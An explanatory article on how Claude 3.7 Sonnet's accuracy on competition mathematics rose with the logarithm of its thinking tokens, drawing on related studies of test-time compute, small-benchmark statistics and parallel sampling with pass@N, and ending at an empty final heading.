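# How Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy rose with the logarithm of its thinking tokens

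## What Anthropic measured in February 2025

In February 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its new language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered competition mathematics problems with an accuracy that rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it used to reason beforehand. Each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points, so each further point required more additional tokens than the one before.

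The claim takes up one sentence and one chart in Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), a post that came out with the model on 24 February. (The same post reports a score of 84.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but that figure comes from many parallel attempts at each question.)

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model produces tokens one at a time, and each takes a broadly similar amount of computation, so the number of tokens is a decent measure of how much computation went into an answer. Thinking tokens are the ones a model writes while reasoning, before its final answer. Researchers call the computation used at this stage test-time compute, or inference compute, to distinguish it from the computation used to train the model.

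According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the technical document for the release, the company taught Claude to reason at length through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the attempts that score well become more likely. Users could switch this "extended thinking" on or off.

Developers could also cap the model's thinking by setting a thinking budget. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, offered any value up to the model's output limit of 128,000 tokens. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens, including thinking tokens, so the smallest budget, 1,024 tokens, cost about a cent and a half to use in full, and 128,000 tokens cost $1.92. Long outputs also took time. The software developer Simon Willison tried them the day after the launch, and Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking and long output,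 llm-anthropic 0.14*, describes one request that returned 114,584 tokens. It cost $1.72 and took nearly 27 minutes, because the model has to generate the tokens in a single chain one after another.

The test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which the Mathematical Association of America runs for strong school students. They have three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. This format suits AI testing because a computer can mark the answers and a blind guess is right only about once in a thousand tries. The exam has two versions each year, so there are 30 problems for 2024.

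### The chart that came before

OpenAI had published this kind of plot five months before Anthropic did. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length, with two scatter plots of its accuracy on AIME. One showed accuracy against the compute OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning, and the other showed it against test-time compute. In both plots, accuracy was the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt (pass@1), and it rose steadily with the logarithm of compute.

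On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The step from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens is as wide as the step from 10,000 to 100,000, although the second step contains ten times as many tokens. A straight line on such a chart has the formula

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(tokens)

where b is the slope: the number of percentage points gained each time the tokens go up tenfold. The constant a is the accuracy the line would give at a single token. It only fixes the height of the line and often comes out negative, which is harmless, since nobody runs the model there.

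If b = 30 and a model scores 20% with 1,000 tokens, then a is −70, and the formula gives 50% at 10,000 tokens and 80% at 100,000. Doubling the tokens adds 30 × log₁₀(2), or about 9 points, from any starting number. Going from 20% to 50% takes 9,000 more tokens, which cost 13.5 cents per problem at Anthropic's rate, while going from 50% to 80% takes 90,000 more, which cost $1.35. Gaining a single point takes about 80 more tokens when starting from 1,000 and about 8,000 when starting from 100,000, but the line looks equally steep at both places. The philosopher Toby Ord objects, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), that charts of this type make the returns look better than they are.

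The line also can't continue forever, because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. Over a wide enough range of thinking tokens, the data has to form an S-curve that is fairly straight between about 20% and 80% accuracy. "Logarithmic" describes only that middle section, so how well it fits a given chart depends on which part of the curve the chart covers.

The slope of 30 comes from OpenAI's test-time panel, which Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads as a climb from roughly 20% to 80%, or 60 points over two tenfold steps in compute. OpenAI left the numbers off its horizontal axes, but Ord works out that each covers about a hundredfold range, and a later version of the chart with relative numbers confirms this. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the same range. OpenAI did not disclose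 the absolute amounts of compute, so the range could run from a thousand tokens to a hundred thousand, or between quite different numbers.

### What Anthropic added

Anthropic's chart used the same exam and put tokens on the horizontal axis, so anyone who knows the price per million tokens can work out what a given accuracy costs.

Claude's thinking budget also mattered because developers could set it to a number and try several points along the compute curve on their own problems. The day after o1 appeared, ARC Prize, the organisation behind a well-known puzzle benchmark, complained in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that OpenAI had fixed one point on that curve for developers and hidden where it lay. ARC Prize argued that once a model can use a variable amount of compute, a benchmark score is meaningful only if the compute is reported with it. OpenAI later let users choose between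 low, medium and high effort.

Anthropic stressed that extended thinking gave the "very same model" more time rather than switching the user to a different system. The training is therefore the same at every point on Claude's curve. By contrast, when a company compares an ordinary model with a separate reasoning model, some of the difference comes from the tokens and some from the training, and outsiders can't easily separate the two. Claude's curve still depends on how the model was trained, and Anthropic said it had optimised somewhat less for competition problems than for practical business tasks. Another model could have a curve of a different height or slope.

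### Tokens allowed and tokens used

It is unclear whether the horizontal axis of Anthropic's chart shows the number of tokens Claude was allowed to use or the number it actually used. The body of the post relates accuracy to the number of thinking tokens the model is "allowed to sample". The caption also refers to tokens allowed per problem, but adds that Claude "generally stops short" of its budget and that the plot includes the tokens Claude used to summarise its final answer. The text description accompanying the image defines the axis as the number of tokens "used in its thinking process".

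Anthropic most likely set a series of budgets, ran the exam at each, and plotted accuracy against the tokens Claude actually produced. If the axis showed budgets, there would be no reason to mention the summary tokens, since the tester sets the budget. This is an inference, though, and the caption's first sentence suggests that the axis does show budgets.

The two readings give different curves. Here is an invented example, in which the model uses most of a small budget and less than a third of a large one:

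| Tokens allowed | Tokens used, on average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3,500 | 40% |
| 16,000 | 10,000 | 54% |
| 64,000 | 20,000 | 63% |

Plotted against the logarithm of tokens used, these three measurements lie on a nearly straight line, with accuracy rising about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Plotted against the logarithm of tokens allowed, the curve flattens, with a slope of 23 points per tenfold increase over the first step and 15 over the second. Applying the slope of 30 to the token budget would predict a 36-point gain from a sixteenfold increase, but the actual gain was 23 points.

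Both curves are legitimate, but they have different uses. Tokens used is the right axis for measuring cost, because customers pay only for the tokens the model produces. For someone setting the budget, the right axis is tokens allowed, because it is the only one of the two they control. The number of tokens used is a result of the experiment, since it depends on when the model stops, which depends on the problem.

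A smaller complication is that counting summary tokens along with thinking tokens makes the line look a little steeper. A 500-token summary adds 50% to a chain of 1,000 thinking tokens but less than 1% to a chain of 64,000, so including it moves the leftmost dots to the right and hardly moves the others.

Anthropic did not report how much of its thinking budget Claude left unused on AIME, but Claude clearly stopped early outside Anthropic's own tests as well. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025), which tested models on humorous captions, varied the budget of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that most responses ran to hundreds of tokens, far below what the budgets permitted. The gap on AIME was presumably smaller, because jokes need less working out than olympiad-style algebra. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025), a newsletter post from the week of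 the launch, therefore seems mistaken in treating early stopping as a feature of Anthropic's internal tests and in describing the developers' version as one that thinks until it reaches the requested number of tokens and then answers. An October 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation page *Extended thinking* warned that Claude might not use its whole budget, "especially at ranges above 32k", and the current version calls the budget a target rather than a strict cap.

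So it is safest to use the chart only for the shape of the relationship. Anthropic published no table of the plotted values and no fitted slope, and the text of its post doesn't include error bars, a list of the budgets tested or the number of runs on the exam. Estimating the slope b requires measuring dots on the image or using other data. Ord used Epoch AI's results for the same model on a different AIME benchmark and found a slope close to the one on OpenAI's chart.

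### How much thirty problems can settle

The missing error bars matter more because AIME 2024 is a very small test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) points out that a single problem moves the score by about 3.3 points, and that changing the random seed can easily shift the result by one or two problems, enough to make rankings of models unstable.

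The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. If a model can solve a share p of all AIME-style problems, its standard error on a test of n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6 and n = 30, this gives √(0.24/30) = 0.089, or about 9 percentage points. At the customary 95% confidence level, a measured score of 60% is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from the low 40s to the high 70s.

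Two kinds of luck can affect such a score. One is the luck of the run, since a model that samples its reasoning afresh each time may solve a problem in one run and miss it in the next. Averaging several runs reduces this variation. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a paper on training a mathematics and coding model, reports that averaging 16, 32 or 64 runs of AIME 2024 leaves a standard deviation of 1.8, 1.2 or 0.7 points, which implies six or seven points for a single run. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine small open models and put the run-to-run standard deviation at 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is unlikely to be a standard deviation on AIME, because 30 independent problems can't produce one above 9.1 points. It is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. Their advice to average at least ten runs holds either way.

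The other kind is the luck of which 30 problems the examiners happened to set, and no amount of repetition removes it. Imagine a model that always solves 18 of the problems and always fails the other 12. Every run returns exactly 60%, the run-to-run variation is zero, and the full 9 points of uncertainty about its ability on other AIME problems remain. (For a model that solves some problems only half the time, part of the 9 points is luck of the run, and averaging does remove that part.)

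This is less damaging to Anthropic's curve than to a single score, because Claude presumably faced the same problems at every budget. If the 2024 exam happened to suit it, all the dots are too high, but the slope changes much less. A rise as large as OpenAI's, from 20% to 80%, is 18 problems out of 30, which is too many to be chance. The curve's exact shape is harder to establish. With a slope of 30, doubling the tokens adds 9 points, or fewer than three problems. If the curve had begun to flatten, the last doubling might have added five points instead of nine, a difference of little more than one problem. Many repeated runs could detect that difference for this particular exam, and they would not have been expensive, since one run of 30 problems with 128,000 tokens each costs less than $58 at list price. Anthropic may well have averaged dozens of runs, but a reader has no way to know.

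No one can now repeat the experiment through Anthropic's own service. The company retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 19 February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. Anthropic's models from version 4.7 onwards reject a token budget and take an effort level instead.

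## Checking the trend against other evidence

Epoch AI ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched off and with thinking budgets of 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Three of Epoch AI's benchmarks are useful for checking Anthropic's trend. *MATH Level 5* consists of 1,324 competition problems, the hardest tier of a widely used collection. GPQA Diamond is a 198-question subset of GPQA. *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* consists of 45 problems from unofficial exams that students in an olympiad training programme wrote to imitate the AIME.

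Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* reports that the model scored 91% on MATH level 5, 79% on GPQA Diamond and 58% on the mock AIME. Vals AI's *GPQA* reports 75.3% with thinking and 67.4% without on the same 198 GPQA Diamond science questions. The standard error on a test of that size is about three points, so the two testers' results agree well enough.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord plotted Epoch AI's scores against the number of output tokens. On MATH level 5, the points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet form a clear straight line when tokens are on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy rises by 28 percentage points as the tokens increase about thirtyfold. Since log₁₀(30) is 1.48, the slope is 28 / 1.48, or about 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens and a little under 6 points per doubling.

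This supports Anthropic's chart, and the test is 44 times the size of AIME 2024, so luck with individual problems hardly matters. The weakness is that the points are unevenly spaced. Epoch AI reports that extended thinking multiplied the model's output by 10 to 20, depending on the setting, so the three thinking runs probably sit within about a factor of two of each other, far from the run without thinking. One point on the left and a cluster on the right will fit a fairly straight line whatever happens in between. The data establish that accuracy rose a lot over a thirtyfold range, but they are weaker evidence about the shape of the rise.

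The token budget quadrupled from the smallest thinking run to the largest, but actual output only about doubled.

Outside mathematics, the larger budgets improved the model's results very little. Epoch AI combines more than 42 benchmarks into a capabilities index. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet (16k thinking)* lists a score of 138 on this index, and Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet (32k thinking)* (2025) and *Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)* both list 139. The previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 133.

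### Training or longer thinking

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had more training than its predecessor, and two analyses of Epoch AI's data tried to separate the effect of that training from the effect of longer thinking. Both assume that Anthropic built the model by adding reasoning training to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evidence for this is weak, since it consists of Anthropic describing the new model with thinking switched off as an upgraded version of the old one.

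Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI measured the improvement in units of training compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to benchmark score for a family of models whose compute they could estimate. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute the ordinary model actually used. They call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. For Claude it was around 10, with individual estimates ranging from 1 to 100.

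Ho and Berg could split this gain because users could switch off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking. They credited training with the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, and longer thinking with the rest. The two contributions were roughly equal. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so splitting a tenfold gain evenly gives a factor of about 3.2 for each.

Ho and Berg noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with thinking switched off, so part of the gain they credited to training came from longer output. Ord corrected for this by extending the newer model's trend line back to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between the line and the older model's score at that length is the gain from training, and any further rise along the line comes from writing more.

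| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 57% | 6 points | 28 points | 91% | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55% | 9 points | 15 points | 79% | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 8% | 4 points | 45 points | 58% | 92% |

(The mock AIME row is a point short because of rounding.)

Most of the disagreement is about whether to credit the extra length of the non-thinking answers to training or to output length. On MATH level 5, where accuracy rises 19 points per tenfold increase in output, answers two to three times as long add 6 to 9 points. Crediting those points to training raises its contribution from 6 points to between 12 and 15 of the 34-point total, or 35% to 44%. That is not far from Ho and Berg's half, although they measured in compute rather than percentage points. Ord's allocation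 seems better for anyone interested in cost, because a customer pays for longer output whether or not Anthropic labels it thinking.

The 92% for the mock AIME is the least reliable of Ord's figures. A gain of 4 points is less than two problems out of 45, and the older model's score of 8% is so close to zero that the trend there is probably not a straight line. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and the gain at equal length was still much smaller than the gain from longer output.

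If the assumption about Claude 3.5 Sonnet is wrong and Anthropic started from a better model, some of the gain at equal length came from other improvements, so reasoning training contributed even less than Ord says. The slope of 19 wouldn't change, because it depends only on runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Ord's split is about how the gain is paid for. Anthropic pays for training once, while the thirtyfold increase in tokens makes every question cost thirty times as much. The split does not imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have gained 28 points by writing thirty times as much, because reinforcement learning taught the newer model to use such long chains of reasoning.

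### Why accuracy can follow a logarithm

A logarithmic trend doesn't require anything special about the model. It can come from the way difficulty varies across the problems in a test.

Suppose a test has ten problems, and the model needs 1,000 thinking tokens to solve the easiest, 2,000 for the next, then 4,000, and so on up to 512,000 for the hardest. It solves one problem with a budget of 1,000 tokens, two with 2,000, and all ten with 512,000. Each doubling of the budget adds one solved problem, or 10 percentage points of accuracy, so a tenfold increase adds about 33 points.

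More generally, suppose the tokens that problems need are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a low value L and a high value H. For any budget t between them,

accuracy = 100% · log₁₀(t / L) / log₁₀(H / L)

and the slope is 100 / log₁₀(H / L) points per tenfold. Setting L to 500 and H to 512,000 reproduces the ten-problem example.

The same example explains why the S-curve is flat at both ends. Below 1,000 tokens the model solves no problems, and by 512,000 it has solved them all. In practice the curve bends gradually into its flat ends, because most problems in a test probably need a moderate number of tokens, and the model might solve the same problem in 3,000 tokens on one attempt and 12,000 on another.

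On this account, the slope depends on the test as much as on the model. If all ten problems needed between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, accuracy would rise from 0% to 100% in one doubling. This fits the differences in Claude's slope, which was close to 30 on the mock AIME, about 19 on MATH level 5 and below 15 on GPQA Diamond, where Ord found a gain of 15 points for a more than tenfold increase in tokens. A slope measured on one test therefore can't safely be applied to another, even for the same model.

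Ord's slopes are also for tokens used, so they overstate what a user gains by multiplying the budget.

There is some direct evidence that harder problems need more tokens. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two open 32-billion-parameter models at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. On 500 problems graded by difficulty, the best budget ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest grade to about 7,500 for the hardest.

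Their results on 60 AIME problems also have roughly the expected S-shape. The better of the two models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 28.2% with 500 tokens, 37.8% with 2,000, 46.5% with 4,000, 53.8% with 8,000 and 54.9% with 16,000. Its score rose by about 5 points per doubling up to 2,000 tokens, then by about 9, 7 and 1 points with each further doubling.

### Questions that more tokens don't solve

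The explanation assumes that every problem can be solved with enough tokens. This is reasonable for competition mathematics, where the model can work out the answer from the problem statement. It is much less reasonable for a question about an obscure date, because a model that never learned the date can't derive it, and more thinking mostly gives it more time to settle on a guess. Questions about images have a similar problem, because a model that has misread an image will reason from the wrong starting point.

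Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts across its benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them. The tests that barely benefited included identifying where a photograph was taken and writing creative fiction. Because the comparisons include the effects of both reasoning training and longer thinking, the lack of improvement on a benchmark is a fairly strong negative result. On most of the other benchmarks, the reasoning models scored more than five points higher.

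### Allowing more thinking and forcing it

The explanation also depends on a model keeping a right answer once it has found one. Several studies report that models can find a correct answer and then abandon it as they keep thinking, which researchers call overthinking.

Much of this evidence comes from experiments that force a model to continue reasoning. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, published in early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait" when the model tried to finish, so that it kept reasoning. When the thinking budget ran out, they ended the reasoning and made the model answer. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025) found that prompts of this kind raise accuracy at first and then lower it. Its explanation is that extra thinking makes the model's output more variable.

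Zhou and colleagues used the same method, and both of their models did best on AIME with 12,000 tokens. The DeepSeek model's score fell from 55.8% at 12,000 tokens to 54.9% at 16,000, and s1-32B's fell from 47.6% to 45.8%.

The levelling off is believable, but the fall is too small to rely on. With 60 problems, a drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem, and 1.8 points is about one. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.4 points for the smaller drop, which is implausibly narrow for so few problems. Its counts of answers that changed from right to wrong are also inconsistent, with 31 from 1,000 tokens onwards but 79 from 12,000 tokens onwards, even though the first range includes the second.

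Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy falls about as much when a model thinks for a long time on its own as when they forced it to. But models write more on harder problems and get those problems wrong more often, so this comparison can't show that the extra length caused the drop.

A better test includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to make longer reasoning hurt accuracy. In one, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant statements about probability or snippets of Python code, and must then count the fruit. The answer is always two. In another, it predicts a student's grade from details such as sleep and hours of study, and in a third it solves logic-grid puzzles.

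In one version of the experiment, the prompt gave the model a token budget and ordered it, in capital letters, to use all of it. In another, the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking and didn't mention a budget. The researchers then took five responses to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, performance changed as follows when reasoning got longer:

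| Task | Ordered to use the whole budget | No budget mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with mathematical distractions | Worse | Worse |
| Counting, with Python distractions | Worse | No clear trend |
| Predicting grades, without examples | Worse | Worse |
| Predicting grades, with examples | No change | No change |
| Logic-grid puzzles | Better | Worse |

The logic puzzles are the most informative row. Claude did better when the researchers made it think longer, but when it chose the length itself, its longer responses were worse. This is probably because an attempt that has gone wrong takes longer to finish, as the model keeps trying to resolve its contradictions. Someone who looked only at the right-hand column might conclude that Claude should think less about these puzzles, but that would probably lower its accuracy.

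One reader made a similar point under the LessWrong summary of the paper, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, arguing that confusion could cause both the extra length and the errors. That objection is fair for the right-hand column but much weaker for the left-hand one. There, the researchers averaged all the responses at each requested budget, so a few confused responses can't create a difference between budgets.

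The counting result is therefore real, and forcing isn't the whole cause. In a third version, Gema and colleagues told the model that it didn't need to use its whole budget, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got worse with longer reasoning on the mathematical distractions and on the grades without examples. In their reasoning on the counting task, Claude models tended to look for a use for every piece of information in the prompt, which may explain the decline.

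The researchers designed these tasks to expose a weakness, and they found that accuracy on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks stayed high with longer reasoning. Anthropic's AIME chart also comes from allowing Claude to think for longer, which is the gentler intervention. If a budget works purely as a cut-off, raising it can change only the attempts that would have run out of tokens, and most of those would have failed anyway. A higher budget should therefore at worst make no difference on competition mathematics. But for a simple question buried in irrelevant material, a user would do well to compare a small budget with a large one.

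### Running the experiment today

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has been retired, so anyone repeating the test on Claude has to use a newer model, choose an effort level and leave the length of thinking on each problem to the model. The tester can still run the same problems many times at each level and plot accuracy against the average number of tokens used. But the curve will have only a few points, and it won't show accuracy at a chosen token limit. Measuring that requires an open model and software that cuts off its reasoning, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

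The problems would also have to be harder. The best scores Epoch AI now lists are 98% on MATH level 5, 97% on GPQA Diamond and 100% on the mock AIME. A leading model would start so close to the top of these tests that its curve would be almost flat, however much thinking longer helped it on harder questions.

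## Judging the gain from many parallel attempts

Extended thinking uses tokens to lengthen a single chain of reasoning, which researchers call serial scaling. Anthropic also tried parallel scaling, in which a model makes many independent attempts at the same question and some procedure picks one answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA this way, and 96.5% on its physics questions.

For each question, Anthropic sampled many separate chains of reasoning from Claude, each with a budget of up to 64,000 thinking tokens. A separate model, trained to score attempts, rated each one without seeing the right answer. Anthropic took Claude's answer from the top-rated attempt and graded only that answer. The procedure used the "equivalent compute of 256 independent samples". Anthropic didn't explain "equivalent", but it may mean that the total includes the scoring model's computation.

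Claude scored 78.2% on a single attempt, according to Louie in *TAI #141*, a newsletter issue from the week of the launch. Microsoft researchers Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a similar average, between 76% and 78%, when they ran Claude five times on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond for *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. So the parallel attempts added about 7 points, bringing the score to 84.8%. That is 168 right answers, about 13 more than a single attempt gets on average.

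Physics makes up 86 of the 198 questions, so a score of 96.5% there means 83 right answers. That leaves 85 right answers out of 112 in chemistry and biology, or 76%. Balachandran and colleagues found that every reasoning model they tested scored more than 25 points higher in physics than in the other two subjects. They suggest that physics problems often break down into simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology depend more on specialised knowledge. A gap of about 21 points remained even with 256 attempts, perhaps because a fact the model never learned is missing from every attempt.

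On AIME 2024, parallel sampling raised Claude's score from 61.3% to 80.0%, or from an average of 18.4 correct answers out of 30 to 24. That removed nearly half of its errors, compared with 30% on GPQA. But AIME has so few problems that if parallel sampling had gotten two fewer right, the error reduction would have been about the same on both tests.

### Three scores from the same attempts

Anthropic's GPQA chart plots three curves against the number of attempts, N. For majority vote, a question counts as right if the most common of the N answers is right. For the scoring model, it counts if the attempt that model rates highest is right. For pass@N, it counts if at least one of the N attempts is right.

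Here is an invented example with five multiple-choice questions and five attempts at each. The right answer is always A.

| Question | The five answers | Most common | Best rated | Any right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A A A B | A | A | Yes |
| 2 | A A B C D | A | A | Yes |
| 3 | A A B B B | B | A | Yes |
| 4 | A C C C D | C | C | Yes |
| 5 | B B B B D | B | B | No |
| Score | 36% on average | 40% | 60% | 80% |

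The same 25 answers score 40%, 60% or 80% depending on how they are judged, and a single attempt would score 36% on average. The scoring model won't always beat the vote. A poor one might have preferred the lone B on question 1 and tied with the vote.

Majority vote levels off because it can only find the answer that the model gives most often. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority answer is right 68% of the time with five attempts, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, those figures become 32%, 15% and 2%. With enough attempts, the majority answer to each question stops changing, so more attempts don't improve accuracy.

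A scoring model can do better than majority vote because it can pick a right answer that appears in only a few attempts, as on question 3. Its input includes the reasoning as well as the answer, so it may detect a miscopied number or an unjustified step. Anthropic reports that its scoring model kept improving Claude's result beyond the limits of majority vote. But more attempts also produce more mistakes, and taking the top-rated attempt favours the mistakes that the scoring model wrongly rates highest.

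### Why pass@N is a ceiling

No procedure that picks one of N answers can beat pass@N, because it can only succeed when at least one of the answers is correct. Computing pass@N requires the answer key, so nobody could achieve that score in ordinary use. Interconnects warned readers of this at the time, saying that the pass@N line on Anthropic's chart was not an actual evaluation result.

If a model has a probability p of solving a question on each independent attempt, then

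pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model answers a question correctly once in a hundred attempts, its pass@256 on that question is 92%. A majority vote would almost certainly get the question wrong if the model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

In practice researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c right ones, and work out how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one of them:

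pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two right answers in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The researchers then average this over all the questions.

On multiple-choice tests, guessing inflates pass@N. GPQA offers four options, so blind guessing gives a pass@1 of 25%, a pass@5 of 76%, a pass@16 of 99% and a pass@256 of nearly 100%. Guessing helps much less on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, but it still gives a pass@256 of about 23%.

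This undermines one of Microsoft's conclusions. Balachandran and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o had the lowest pass@5 on GPQA among the ordinary models, yet came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average. They took this as a sign that simpler training could have produced the reasoning models' gains. But random guessing with five tries scores about as high as Claude 3.7 Sonnet does on average, so the small gap is weak evidence of hidden ability. The other narrow gap they highlight is also on a multiple-choice test, about spatial relationships on maps. The gaps were large on the tests with open answers, including AIME.

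### Right answers that go unpicked

Pass@N can be far higher than a usable score. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed this seven months before Anthropic's post. On 128 competition-style mathematics problems, pass@N for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.4% with 10,000.

They also tried three realistic ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, a scoring model, and a vote weighted by the scoring model's ratings. The largest improvement from any of the three between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4%, or about one problem.

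To check whether the rare right answers were lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to right answers on easier, school-level problems. More than 90% were sound, so a better scoring model could have used the reasoning to pick out right answers. Anthropic's result suggests that its own scoring model did this to some extent. The plateau in the 2024 paper therefore probably reflects the limits of the small, general-purpose scoring model it used, and other scoring models may not plateau at 100 attempts.

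In Brown and colleagues' best-known result, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the software bugs in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. However, the same tests both selected the successful fixes and scored them, so the 56% is a pass@250, the share of bugs that at least one of the 250 attempts fixed. A programmer with a new bug usually has no finished test for selecting the right fix.

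Anthropic's own programming result is closer to real use. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic threw out attempts that broke tests already visible in the code, ranked the rest with a scoring model and used no hidden tests. Claude's score rose from 63.7% to 70.3% on the 489 problems that Anthropic could run. (Claude's usual single-attempt score, 62.3%, counts 11 other problems as failures, so comparing it with 70.3% overstates the gain.)

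### What 256 attempts cost

If every attempt used its full budget, one GPQA question would take 256 × 64,000 tokens, or 16.4 million. At the list price of $15 per million, that would cost about $246, compared with 96 cents for one attempt. All 198 questions would cost about $48,700, or about $3,700 for each of the 13 or so extra right answers.

The true figure is lower because Claude generally stops well before its budget runs out. If the attempts averaged, say, 10,000 tokens, the cost would be about $38 per question. Anthropic also pays for hardware and electricity rather than the list price. Brown and colleagues explain that many attempts at one question are relatively cheap to run because they share the same prompt and can keep the chips busier than ordinary chat does.

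Making 256 attempts uses about 256 times as many tokens as making one, whatever their length. A gain of 6.6 points over that range averages 2.7 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Ord's figures for longer thinking on GPQA Diamond imply a little under 15 points per tenfold increase. The comparison is somewhat unfair to parallel scaling, which started from 78%, after the easier gains had been made.

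Parallel scaling saves a lot of time because the attempts can run simultaneously, so the user waits only for the slowest. A single chain of 16.4 million tokens would exceed Claude's output limit, and at the speed Willison measured, it would take about 64 hours.

Anthropic described parallel scaling as research and did not include it in the model released in February 2025. Developers could still send a question several times and take a vote among the answers, but they had no access to the scoring model.

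### More attempts or longer ones

A fixed number of tokens can be used for one long attempt or several shorter ones. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* compared the two on mathematics problems, using three small open models and a budget of 16,000 tokens. Taking a majority vote over several independent attempts was up to about 22 points more accurate than forcing a single chain of thought to continue.

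Much of that 22-point lead arose because forcing the single chain to run longer made it less accurate. On school-level problems, the smallest model normally used 385 tokens and scored 82.2%. Extending its reasoning to about 16,000 tokens lowered the score to 70.3%, while using the same number of tokens for parallel attempts raised it to about 92%. The single chain did best at 1,100 tokens, where it scored 87.3%. Parallel attempts beat that by about 5 points, using about fifteen times as many tokens.

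The experiment suggests that once a model has finished by itself, another attempt is a better use of tokens than forcing it to continue. It is weaker evidence about raising Claude's thinking budget, because a larger budget lets an unfinished attempt finish.

The gain depends on the task too, as the UK's AI Security Institute has also found. Balachandran and colleagues gave GPT-4o either up to 256 independent calls or up to 32 rounds of feedback on its previous answer. Independent calls helped more on AIME 2025, while feedback helped more on small versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities). Neither helped much on large versions. Both results are upper bounds, because the feedback came from a copy of the model that had access to the right answer, and the independent calls counted as a success if any one was right.

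For the travelling salesman problem, though, a user could reach the upper bound for independent calls by keeping the shortest valid route, which is the best possible route if any attempt found it. Chemistry questions have no similarly simple way to pick out the right answer.

### Parallel attempts in later products

AI companies have since begun selling access to models that use parallel computation. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) describes a mode that explores several hypotheses at once, which Google offers to AI Ultra subscribers. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel test-time compute.

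OpenAI's launch post *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) introduced a setting called "ultra" that by default coordinates four agents (copies of the model that use software tools to carry out tasks). Ultra raised the model's score from 88.8% to 91.9% on a test of command-line work and from 90.4% to 92.2% on a test of web research. OpenAI says ultra uses more tokens but finishes demanding tasks sooner.

These agents can divide a task and combine their results, whereas Claude's 256 attempts were independent. The group may produce an answer that no single agent would have reached, so pass@N for independent attempts is no longer a strict upper limit on accuracy.

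### Comparing reported scores

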